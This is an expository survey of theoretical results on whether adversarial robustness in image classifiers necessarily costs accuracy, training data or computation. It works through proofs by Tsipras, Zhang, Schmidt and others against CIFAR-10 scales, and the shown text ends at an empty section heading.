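# Do the proven tradeoffs of adversarial robustness apply to real image data? Accuracy, data and computation compared

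## What robustness is and what it might cost

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to give the right answer even when someone has slightly altered its input to mislead it. A classifier is any rule that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. For images, the input is a grid of numbers recording how much red, green and blue each pixel contains, and the label is a word such as "cat" or "truck". An input that someone has deliberately and slightly altered so that the classifier gets it wrong is called an adversarial example. Researchers have studied the problem since about 2004, at first for spam filters and malware detectors (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019, *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*). The field became large a decade later, after Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice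 could make an accurate neural network name the wrong object.

Many early defences failed as soon as someone designed an attack against them. The defences that survived tend to make a network less accurate on unaltered inputs and slower to train. Since 2018 theorists have proved that some tradeoff of this kind is unavoidable on certain tasks, but most of these proofs concern artificial data, and how far they apply to photographs is an open question.

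### The budget and the two accuracies

An attacker who could change an image without limit could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a truck, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. Researchers therefore limit the size of the change to a perturbation budget, written ε. They also specify a norm for measuring that size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

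The standard test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of colour pictures, 32 pixels by 32, in ten classes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust models, uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for these pictures. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to lie between 0 and 1, so this budget allows a change of eight steps, about 3% of the range. An attacker can change a value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, and can alter all 3,072 values in a picture this way at once. The ranking's ℓ2 budget is 0.5, which allows an attacker to move every value about 2.3 steps or a single value through half its range. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes, the ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. These budgets are conventions, chosen so that the true label should stay the same. Far larger budgets make the test pointless. *Towards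 Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half the range can turn every image into the same grey square.

How often a classifier is right depends on the inputs it meets. The data distribution, D, is the chance process that produces inputs x together with their correct labels y. Nobody can write it down for photographs; researchers have only samples from it. For a classifier f,

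standard accuracy = Pr[ f(x) = y ]

robust accuracy = Pr[ f(x + δ) = y for every change δ of size at most ε ]

where the probability is over pairs (x, y) from D. Making no change at all is always within the budget, so robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy.

Standard accuracy is easy to estimate by counting correct answers on a test set. Robust accuracy is much harder to estimate because the model must be right for every allowed change to an image. There are too many changes to check one by one, and exact computation is intractable in general. Evaluators instead run attacks and count the images the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might fool the model on more images. One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues trained classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under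 a one-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. Croce and colleagues make inflated figures less likely by running the same four attacks in sequence on every model, trying each attack only on images that the earlier ones failed to break.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the most successful general method for making networks robust. Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to lower its loss L, a number that is large when the network's answer is far from the correct label. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

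minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with δ no larger than ε.

The training program alternates between two steps. In the inner step, it keeps the network fixed and attacks it. It finds the direction in which changing each pixel value would raise the loss, moves each value a little that way, brings any that exceed the budget back within it, and repeats. In the outer step, it adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, which keep their original labels. It then attacks the network afresh with the next batch of images, since the old changes may no longer work on the new parameters. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues repeated the inner pixel changes seven times, moving each value by two each time, within a budget of eight.

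The inner step is not guaranteed to find the worst change, but experiments suggest that it comes close. When Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around a test image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. A rare and much worse change could still exist where this kind of search does not reach.

### Three costs

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) write in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that robustness may lower standard accuracy and require more training data and computing time.

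The accuracy cost is the standard accuracy given up to gain robust accuracy. For example, spammers can reword messages at will, so a spam filter that ignores wording and uses only the sender's address will be harder to trick. It will also misfile some ordinary mail, because the wording was useful evidence even though it was easy to fake. For image models, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares robust networks with ordinary ones. Its most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack, while its best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on unaltered images. Some of that 5.9-point gap reflects differences in network design.

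The statistical tradeoff is that robust learning needs more training examples. A new cashier can learn to tell a ten from a twenty after seeing one of each, but has to see many more notes, new and worn, to learn which differences distinguish a real note from a careful forgery.

The computational cost is the extra computing time or model size needed to find, store or run a robust classifier. A solution can be slow to find even when it is quick to test. Someone who has forgotten the code of a four-digit bicycle lock, for example, can test any code in a second but may have to try ten thousand of them. In adversarial training, much of the extra computation comes from the inner step, the attack. *SORA* (2026) counts one forward and one backward pass through the network per batch for ordinary training, and eleven of each for adversarial training with a ten-step attack. Robustness may also require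 a larger network. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks which could learn to classify unaltered images assigned every image to the same class under strong adversarial training.

A loss of accuracy is an inherent tradeoff if no possible classifier for a distribution can be robust without it, whatever the algorithm, the amount of data or the size of the model. The need for more data or computation cannot be inherent in that sense, because unlimited data or computing power would meet it. It may still be unavoidable for anyone who has to learn from a finite sample with limited computing power.

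### Five possible worlds

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four mutually exclusive explanations of why every known classification algorithm was vulnerable. Six months later Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, noticed that the list had a gap. A robust classifier could exist, and somebody could even hand over its full description, while the labels it assigns remained intractable to compute. Degwekar and colleagues arranged the resulting five cases as "worlds", for a task that is easy to learn when robustness is not required:

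1. No robust classifier exists. Every rule is either often wrong or easy to fool, and neither data nor computing power can help.
2. A robust classifier exists, but every such classifier is too slow to run.
3. A robust classifier exists that runs efficiently, but learning it takes too many examples.
4. An efficient robust classifier exists and a moderate number of examples is enough to identify it, but the search for it takes too much computing.
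5. Nothing stands in the way, and researchers have yet to find the right algorithm.

Theorists have constructed tasks that belong to each of the first four worlds, but this doesn't establish which world everyday object recognition belongs to. The answer affects how research money should be spent. Collecting more images would be worth the money in World 3 but a waste in World 1, while in World 5 the best investment is research on training methods.

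The scheme is coarse, as Degwekar and colleagues warn. They count a computation as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem, and a classifier as successful if its accuracy passes a fixed high mark. Robust training that took eleven times as long as ordinary training would still count as efficient. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, points out that a robust classifier may have to be more complex than an accurate one, a possibility that falls partly between the worlds. Its extreme form is World 2, but a milder form, in which robust networks need to be several times larger than today's, would fit inside World 5 and still require a lot of computing power.

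Nakkiran doubts that natural images belong to World 1, as do Bubeck and colleagues, because people seem to recognise objects accurately and seem unaffected by changes of the size that fool networks. Tsipras and colleagues are less sure, since people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks exploit brittle patterns that human vision ignores.

### How a valid theorem can fail to describe images

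A proof about robustness can be correct and still not apply to photographs. One reason is that theorists need a distribution they can write down, such as two overlapping clouds of points or random strings of zeros and ones, and the proof may depend on a feature of it that images do not share. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, proved limits on robustness for random binary strings. They state that their bounds, like the others known at the time, do not cover the distributions that generate images.

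Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a distribution r-separated if any two inputs of different classes lie at least 2r apart. For such a distribution, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is perfectly accurate and also robust to changes smaller than r. An attacker who moves an input by less than r leaves it closer to its own class than to any other, so its label does not change. If images are r-separated for some r above the usual budgets, then no theorem that places a task in World 1 at those budgets can apply to them. Separation alone does not show which of the other four worlds images belong to, because the nearest-class rule requires knowing every image that each class could contain.

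The other reason is that a theorem may apply to only one hypothesis class, meaning the set of classifiers that a learning method can choose from, or only one type of learning algorithm. Nakkiran argues that the tradeoff seen in practice could come from the structure of current classifiers rather than from the task itself. In an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, which Bubeck and colleagues discuss, the difficulty came from the networks. The task was to tell points on one high-dimensional sphere from points on a larger sphere with the same centre. Leading neural networks learned it but had adversarial examples near most points. A simple rule, which compares a point's distance from the centre with a cut-off between the two radii, is accurate, robust and trivial to compute.

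### Two definitions of adversarial error

The formula for robust accuracy given above compares the classifier's answer on the altered input with the label of the original. Some theorists compare it with the true label of the altered input instead. Write c(x) for the true label of x, and x′ for an altered version within the budget. The attacker succeeds

under the original-label definition, if f(x′) ≠ c(x) for some x′;

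under the true-label definition, if f(x′) ≠ c(x′) for some x′.

The two definitions coincide when no alteration within the budget changes an input's true label. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after every pixel value has moved by eight steps, so the choice of definition should make little difference on the image benchmarks. Experimenters use the original-label definition because it requires only the labels already in the dataset, whereas the true-label definition requires a correct label for every possible alteration. Theorists use both, sometimes in the same paper. Bubeck and colleagues, for example, introduce robust learning with the true-label definition and then prove their theorems with the original-label one.

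Outside image data, the two definitions can give opposite results. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) consider strings of bits labelled by whether the number of ones is odd or even, so changing any one bit changes the correct label. If the attacker may change one bit, the correct rule fails on every input under the original-label definition, because its answer changes with the true label, but it never fails under the true-label definition. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) shows that if the attacker may turn any input into any other, the best classifier under the original-label definition gives every input the same answer, while the best under the true-label definition is the correct rule.

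A theorem that proves a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness under the original-label definition may thus reflect only a budget large enough to cross a real boundary between classes. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) shows that when the budget suits the separation between the classes, the most accurate classifier is also the most robust. On some distributions, however, a budget only slightly too large makes the most accurate and most robust classifiers disagree on half of all inputs. Chowdhury and Urner propose varying the budget across inputs, making it larger where the classes are far apart and smaller where they are close.

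The true-label definition excludes such cases, since a perfect classifier has no errors for an attacker to find. Diochnos and colleagues prove limits under this definition for imperfect classifiers, whose small initial error an attacker can enlarge. Tsipras and colleagues use the original-label definition to prove that robustness can conflict with accuracy. The relevance of their proof to images therefore depends partly on whether the attacker in their construction leaves the true class of an input unchanged.

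## Proofs that robustness lowers accuracy

The best-known proof that robustness lowers accuracy comes from Tsipras and colleagues. They built a task in which some of the evidence about the label is good and hard to tamper with, while the rest is almost perfect but easy to reverse. A classifier can't be very accurate without using the easily reversed evidence, which it has to ignore to be robust.

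### One strong feature and many weak ones

The task has two equally likely labels, y = +1 and y = −1. An input is a list of d + 1 numbers, or features:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise;

x₂, …, x_{d+1} are independent draws from N(ηy, 1),

where N(m, v) is the normal distribution with mean m and variance v, and η is a small positive number. Take p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The strong feature x₁ then gives the right label 95% of the time. A single weak feature is nearly useless. Its mean is 0.03 for one label and −0.03 for the other, but its standard deviation is 1, so its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time.

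Together, the weak features predict the label very accurately. Their average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√d = 0.01, so the mean is three standard deviations from zero, on the correct side. A classifier that outputs the sign of this average is right with probability Φ(3), about 99.9%, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 2η = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature. Each shift is small compared with the feature's ordinary variation, but all 10,000 shifts have the same sign, so the mean of the average moves from 0.03y to −0.03y. The averaging classifier's accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The strong feature x₁ is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign, and a classifier that uses only x₁ is 95% accurate with or without the attack. The weak features are non-robust features, patterns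 that predict the label but that a change within the budget can reverse.

The averaging classifier's accuracy depends on the size of the budget ε. At ε = 0.01, the average would stay two standard deviations on the correct side, and the classifier would still be right 97.7% of the time. At ε = 0.03, it would do no better than chance. At ε = 2η, the altered weak features have exactly the other label's distribution, and the proof relies on this match.

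### Why no classifier escapes

The theorem covers every classifier for this task. If its standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most

δp/(1 − p),

which is 19δ when p = 0.95. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% the bound is also 95%, and the classifier that uses only x₁ attains it.

To see why, divide the inputs into two groups. In 95% of them the strong feature agrees with the label, and in the other 5% it contradicts it. Let A be the classifier's error rate on the agreeing inputs and B its error rate on the contradicting ones. Then

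standard error = pA + (1 − p)B.

The attack reverses the weak features and leaves x₁ alone. An agreeing input with label +1 now looks exactly like a contradicting input with label −1. On genuine inputs of that sort the classifier errs by answering +1, which is the correct answer for the attacked input. Averaged over the two labels, its accuracy on attacked agreeing inputs is therefore B. By the same reasoning its accuracy on attacked contradicting inputs is A, so

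accuracy under this attack = pB + (1 − p)A.

A robust classifier must have a large B, which means it must follow the strong feature when the two sorts of evidence conflict. With p = 0.95, each percentage point of B raises accuracy under attack by 0.95 points and lowers standard accuracy by 0.05 points, a ratio of 19 to 1, or p/(1 − p). The ratio for the A term is no higher, because p is at least one half. Accuracy under attack is therefore at most p/(1 − p) times the standard error. Since the standard error is at most δ, accuracy under attack is at most δp/(1 − p).

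The bound applies to any classifier, however it is trained, even one chosen with complete knowledge of the distribution. It therefore holds with infinite data and unlimited computing power. The tradeoff is inherent, as Bunzel describes it, at least for this distribution. The proof also covers nonlinear classifiers, although *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) presents the result as one about linear classifiers.

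Tsipras and colleagues' second theorem is about training linear classifiers. If the weak features are slightly stronger (η of at least 4/√d) and p is at most 0.975, ordinary training produces a classifier with over 99% standard accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives the weak features zero weight, and standard and robust accuracy both equal p.

Theorists have since found related losses in other artificial tasks. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a simplified network that classifies points from normally distributed clouds, inferring the rule from labelled examples in its input. Adversarial training lowers the network's standard accuracy by an amount that more data cannot remove, except in one special case where the loss is zero. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial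 Robustness* (2026), the loss depends on the mix of training data. This model defines an example as hard if its signal is weaker than the budget. Adding hard examples to the training set raises an adversarially trained classifier's standard accuracy on hard test examples but lowers its robust accuracy on them.

### Robust error as a sum of two errors

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's failures under attack into two parts:

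robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lies within ε of its decision boundary, where its answer changes. The equation holds for every classifier and every distribution, since an attacker succeeds either because the answer was already wrong or because a permitted change makes it wrong. It does not prove a tradeoff, because both terms can be zero, as happens when the classes are r-separated for some r above ε and the classifier picks the nearest class.

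Zhang and colleagues give a toy example in which natural error and boundary error conflict. The input is a single number, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between negative and positive in stripes of width ε. With ε = 0.1 there are ten stripes. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no natural error, but every input is within 0.1 of a stripe with the other label, so its boundary error and robust error are both 100%. A classifier that labels every input positive has a natural error of 50%, no boundary error, and a robust error of 50%, the lowest possible.

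This example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attacker succeeds by moving inputs across real boundaries between classes. Chowdhury and Urner warn about attack budgets large enough to allow this. Under the true-label definition, the striped classifier never makes a mistake.

The decomposition has been more useful as a basis for training. Zhang and colleagues used it to derive TRADES, a method that minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary loss on unaltered inputs and a second loss, which measures the difference between the network's outputs on original and altered inputs. In the striped example, training leads to the striped classifier when nearly all the weight is on the first loss, and to the constant classifier when nearly all of it is on the second. TRADES won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which had about 2,000 entries.

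### Small errors close to every input

Another family of proofs shows that if a classifier makes a few mistakes, almost every input lies close to a misclassified one. These proofs rely on concentration of measure, the property that nearly all of a distribution lies close to any set of non-negligible probability. Many simple high-dimensional distributions have this property.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved such a result for their task of telling two concentric spheres apart. The radii are 1 and 1.3. Suppose a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong. In n dimensions, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is then at most about

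Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n.

For n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, this distance is 0.10, a third of the gap between the spheres. Cutting the error rate to one in a million only doubles it, to 0.21. The best arrangement of the errors is a single round cap on the sphere. In 500 dimensions, even a cap covering 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator, and nearly all the rest of the surface lies near the equator.

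The experiments matched the theory. One network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million test points, yet an attack that searched along the spheres still found errors. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error found was 0.18, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. Networks of three designs all came close to the largest average distance to an error that their error rates allowed, which suggests that changing the architecture would not help unless it also reduced the error rate.

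The obstacle disappears if the classifier makes no errors, which is possible on the spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that links every pair of points closer together than a threshold just above √2. Two random points on a sphere of radius r are nearly always about r√2 apart, so the points on the inner sphere all link up and those on the outer sphere stay isolated. The resulting classifier is almost perfect, even against an attacker who can move a point by an eighth of the gap between the spheres.

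Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to every concentrated distribution. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, restate it compactly. Let E be the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong. The probability of E is the classifier's standard risk. Under the true-label definition, an attacker succeeds on exactly those inputs that lie within ε of E. Define the concentration function h(α, ε) as the smallest probability that this enlarged set can have, over all sets E with probability at least α. It follows at once that

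adversarial risk ≥ h(standard risk, ε).

The hard part is calculating h. Mathematicians have usually studied sets that contain at least half of the distribution, whereas a good classifier gets perhaps 1% of inputs wrong. The 2018 paper extends the results for large sets to small ones with a short proof by contradiction. Suppose that over 99% of the distribution lies within a distance b of any set with probability at least one half, and that E has probability 1%. If at most half of all inputs lay within b of E, the remaining inputs would have probability at least one half, so over 99% of the distribution would lie within b of them. That would include some point of E, so one of the remaining inputs would lie within b of E, which is a contradiction. More than half of all inputs therefore lie within b of E, and applying the property again shows that over 99% lie within 2b of E.

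If inputs have n independent coordinates and an attacker may replace any b of them, the attacker can reach E from at least a fraction 1 − exp(−b²/n)/α of inputs, where α is the probability of E. With 10,000 coordinates and an error rate of 1%, replacing 304 coordinates, about 3%, is enough to cause an error on 99% of inputs. This figure does not apply to images, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent. If images were equally concentrated, though, even a 1% error rate would leave almost every image open to a small attack.

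The inequality gives a weaker bound for a more accurate classifier, because E is smaller, and no bound for a perfect one. It therefore does not show that robustness lowers accuracy. In the Tsipras task, by contrast, robust accuracy has to fall to zero as standard accuracy approaches 100%. The two results are compatible because they use different definitions of an adversarial example, as Mahloujifar and colleagues explain in the 2019 paper.

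### Limits on perfect classifiers

Two other results from 2018 use similar geometry but also apply to classifiers that make no errors. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, count an attack as successful if it changes the classifier's answer, even if the original answer was wrong. Diochnos and colleagues call this the prediction-change definition. It matches the true-label definition if the classifier was right about the original input and the attack doesn't change the true label.

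Fawzi and colleagues suppose that a generator g produces images from a list of d random numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. Many image-generating networks work this way. They also suppose that g is smooth. In the simplest case this means that moving the list by a distance t changes the image by at most Lt, for some constant L. If the classifier assigns no more than half of the images to any one class, then the share of images whose label a change of size s can flip is at least

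1 − √(π/2) · exp(−s²/2L²).

A change of size 2L is therefore enough for 83% of images. On this scale, the typical length of an image is about √d. For L = 1, the change is 20% of that length when d is 100 and 2% when d is 10,000.

The altered images in this theorem are ones that g can produce. If a classifier labels every image from g correctly, an attacker can change its label only by turning a genuine image of one class into a genuine image of another. The theorem then shows that the classes lie close together, which is hard to call a flaw in the classifier. Fawzi and colleagues similarly argue that, because human vision is also a classifier, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with many inputs if small changes do not fool people.

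Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, need no generator. They treat an image with n pixel values as a point in a cube with sides of length 1, and they assume that no part of the cube is too crowded. Let U be the greatest density that a class reaches anywhere, relative to an even spread over the whole cube. If the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to that class, then the share of its images that are either misclassified or open to an ℓ2 attack of size ε is at least

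1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

For an evenly spread class, U is 1, so the bound at the CIFAR-10 budget of ε = 0.5 is 93%. That would rule out robust classification.

Real image classes are far from evenly spread, and the bound is very sensitive to this. If a class filled only half the range of each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values, its density would be 2 to the power 3,072. The formula would then give a negative number, and so no information, until ε reached about 18, more than thirty times the usual budget. The bound is even less informative for the ℓ∞ norm, because the formula is the same but the budgets are far smaller. At 8/255 it gives no information even when U is 1. Shafahi and colleagues offer a tighter version for classes that fill a small part of the cube, but they also show that little improvement is possible in general.

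Shafahi and colleagues also prove that more pixels do not in themselves make images harder to classify robustly. If each pixel of a handwritten digit becomes a b × b block of identical pixels, the ℓ2 change needed to fool every possible classifier grows by exactly a factor of b, as does the image's ℓ2 norm. Robustness depends instead on how widely the images of a class are spread. They conclude that every task has some limit on robustness, but that nobody can know the exact limit for real images.

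### Data with few underlying dimensions

Images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests. Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, cite estimates that CIFAR-10 images have about 35 underlying dimensions, against 3,072 pixel values. They study the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy in data with this structure, whereas earlier theorists had found it in normally distributed data that spread out in every dimension.

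In their model, a short list z of k hidden numbers determines each input. A matrix W turns z into d numbers, and an increasing function φ then rescales each of them:

x = φ(Wz).

The label depends on z alone. Let σ be the smallest factor by which W stretches any change in z. When φ leaves its input unchanged, an attacker who moves x by an ℓ2 distance ε can shift the z inferred from x by at most ε/σ. The Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the highest possible standard accuracy, ignores any part of the change that no z could have produced. If σ grows without limit as d increases, the shift from a fixed ε shrinks to zero. Javanmard and Mehrabi prove that the boundary error of the Bayes-optimal classifier then also falls to zero, so in the limit the most accurate classifier is also the most robust.

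The effect comes from redundancy. Suppose every pixel has the same variance and W stretches all directions equally. Then σ = √(d/k), or about 9 for CIFAR-10's dimensions. An attacker would have to change the picture by a distance of 9 to move the hidden numbers by 1. The Tsipras task lacks this redundancy because each weak feature has its own independent noise.

The result is much weaker for the ℓ∞ budgets that most benchmarks use. An attacker who changes all d pixel values by ε moves the image an ℓ2 distance of ε√d, which grows as fast as σ. In the equal-stretch example, the condition then requires ε√k to shrink to zero, which does not happen with a fixed budget such as 8/255.

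Low-dimensional structure in the data does not make every classifier robust. Javanmard and Mehrabi show that a classifier that uses a single pixel keeps a constant boundary error however large d becomes. But in the simplest version of their model, with linear classifiers and no rescaling, adversarial training finds a robust classifier without being given W. If images fit this model, a loss of accuracy under ℓ2 attacks would come from the training method or the network, and better methods could remove it.

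Morris and colleagues reach a related conclusion without assuming low dimension. They compare the most accurate classifier for a two-class task with the most robust one, without restricting the type of classifier. The distance between the two decision boundaries is at most proportional to ε if the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth, and to √ε if it has corners. They assume that both classes have continuous densities whose difference grows steadily on either side of the boundary.

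Their theorem bounds a distance, not a loss of accuracy. In high dimensions, a thin strip around a boundary can contain almost all the data. In the Tsipras example, nearly every input lies within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.06 of the averaging classifier's boundary, so a small shift of the boundary could change how most inputs are classified. The constants in the theorem also typically grow with the number of dimensions.

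### Changing the definition of robust error

Some researchers trace the tradeoff to the way the field defines robust error. In the Tsipras example, a typical input with label +1 has weak features that average 0.03, and the attack moves this average to −0.03. Under the data distribution, the altered input's weak features favour −1 by about 66 million to one and its strong feature favours +1 by 19 to one, so the combined odds are about 3.5 million to one for −1. The most accurate classifier therefore outputs −1, which counts as an error when robust error is measured against the original label.

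Arun Sai Suggala and colleagues proposed in 2018 to count a change as adversarial only if it leaves the correct label unchanged, and found that robustness then no longer conflicts with accuracy. Tianyu Pang and colleagues (2022) also argued that a proper definition could reconcile the two goals, and theirs compares a model's output on an altered input with the correct probabilities for that same altered input. Under such a definition, a classifier that has learned the true probabilities everywhere is both as accurate and as robust as possible.

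Whether this standard is right depends on where the label comes from. If a spammer rewords a message until it looks exactly like ordinary mail, the message is still spam, so the original-label definition is right to count it as an error when a filter lets it through. In the striped example of Zhang and colleagues, an input's position alone determines its label, so moving it into another stripe changes its class, and the redefinition is reasonable.

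The choice of definition matters little for photographs at the usual perturbation sizes, which leave the object recognisable. If every image also determines its correct label, the rule that assigns those labels is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust under either definition, so no inherent tradeoff can exist. The Tsipras theorem can describe photographs only if some of them become ambiguous when a classifier ignores every detail an attacker could reverse, and those details still reveal the label.

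### What each proof assumes about the data

- Tsipras and colleagues need robust evidence that leaves the label uncertain (p below 1), along with many weak features that together settle it. The budget must be at least twice the weak features' average signal.
- The striped example of Zhang and colleagues needs classes that alternate over distances no larger than the budget.
- Gilmer and colleagues need data spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and a classifier with some error.
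- Mahloujifar and colleagues also need a classifier with some error, but any distribution will do if nearly all of it lies within the budget of every set as large as the set of errors.
- Fawzi and colleagues need a smooth generator. The change that fools a classifier is small relative to the image only if the generator has many random inputs.
- Shafahi and colleagues need each class to spread over much of the space of possible images, without dense clusters.
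- Javanmard and Mehrabi, whose result removes the tradeoff, need labels that depend on a few hidden numbers and an image so redundant that the budget can barely shift them.
- Morris and colleagues, who limit how far the robust boundary can move, need two classes with continuous densities and a clear change in the more likely label at the boundary.

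## Proofs that robustness needs more data

In the Tsipras task, an attacker can completely reverse the weak features, so no amount of data will help. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a task where the attacker's budget is too small to do that. An accurate and robust classifier exists for this task, but finding it takes many more examples than finding one that is only accurate.

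### The Gaussian model

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input is a list of d numbers,

x = yθ + σg,

where θ is a fixed pattern that the learner does not know, g is a list of independent draws from N(0, 1), and σ is the noise level. The pattern has length √d, so its typical entry has a size of about 1. Inputs of one class are noisy copies of the pattern, and inputs of the other are noisy copies of its negative.

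Anyone who knew θ could classify x by multiplying each of its entries by the matching entry of θ and taking the sign of the sum. If every entry of θ is +1 or −1, the sum averages d for inputs with label +1, and an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can lower it by at most εd. With ε = 1/4, the average is still at least 3d/4, so this classifier is robust.

A learner with a single labelled example can use w = yx, a noisy copy of θ, in place of θ. The total for a new input still averages d, but its standard deviation is now about σ²√d, because noise in w multiplies noise in x. If σ = c·d^(1/4), the average is 1/c² standard deviations above zero for any d. If c is about 0.65 or less, the classifier's error is at most about 1%.

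The same classifier is easy to attack. The attacker moves every number in x by ε in the direction that lowers the total, which subtracts ε times the sum of the absolute values of w. Since w is mostly noise, this sum is about 0.8σd, much larger than the sum for θ, which is d. Averaging n labelled examples divides the noise in w by √n, so the classifier starts to withstand the attack when n passes about 0.64ε²σ². Because σ² is proportional to √d, the number of examples needed grows as ε²√d.

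The gap is easiest to see with very high-dimensional inputs. With d = 100 million, σ = 60 and ε = 1/4, the averaging classifier reaches 99.7% standard accuracy from one example, but it needs roughly 150 examples to classify half of the attacked inputs correctly.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that averaging is close to the best possible method. For budgets from d^(−1/4)/4 up to 1/4, the number of examples n needed for robust learning satisfies

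c₁ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c₂ε²√d,

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. With fewer examples than the lower limit, every learning algorithm has a robust error of almost 50% or more, however much computing power it has.

### Why no algorithm escapes

The proof of the lower limit treats θ as random, with each entry drawn from N(0, 1). After n examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is their average, shrunk towards zero to allow for the noise. A typical entry of this estimate has size √(n/(σ² + n)), which is about 1/60 after one example when σ is 60. Given these examples, new inputs are centred on the estimate if their label is +1 and on its negative if their label is −1, with the same spread for both labels.

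An attacker can subtract the estimate from every +1 input and add it to every −1 input. Both classes then centre on zero, and the training data can't be used to tell them apart. The attack stays within the budget if the largest entry of the estimate is at most ε. The largest of d normal draws is about √(2 log d), which explains the logarithm in the lower limit.

This attacker needs to know the training examples but not the learning algorithm, and makes the same change to every input in a class. The limit therefore also applies when nobody attacks individual inputs but the class averages shift slightly between training and use.

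But this result is an average over all possible patterns, so an algorithm that starts with some knowledge of the right pattern could need fewer examples. Schmidt and colleagues point out that convolutional networks, the usual design for images, have some knowledge of images built in, and that real images may be less noisy than the model's data.

### The bound at the size of a CIFAR-10 image

CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, so √d is about 55 and d^(1/4) is about 7.4. The typical signal in each pixel is 1, so noise of d^(1/4) would be over seven times the signal. The main theorem does not specify the constant c. The detailed proof guarantees 1% error from one example only for noise up to 0.69, which is less than the signal. The calculation above allows noise up to about 4.8.

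The theorem shows how fast the number of examples needed for robustness grows, not how many are needed. With ε = 1/4, the proof's upper bound, 64ε²√d, is 222 examples. Its lower bound, ε²σ²/(8 log d), is about 0.05 of an example even with σ = 7.4, so at this image size it doesn't rule out any number of examples.

Nobody can learn CIFAR-10 from one image, so a more realistic version of the model would make ordinary learning harder too. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) rescales the model so that ordinary learning takes n₀ examples. Robust learning then takes about ε²√(d/n₀) times as many, and there is a gap only if d is much larger than n₀/ε⁴. For CIFAR-10, d = 3,072, so n₀ would have to be far below 12 at ε = 1/4, and far below 192 even at ε = 1/2, the upper end of the range the paper considers. Accurate CIFAR-10 classifiers train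 on 50,000 images, so the Gaussian model, taken literally, predicts that robust learning needs no extra data for images this small. If robust learning on CIFAR-10 needs more data, the cause must be something the model leaves out.

### Binary inputs and thresholding

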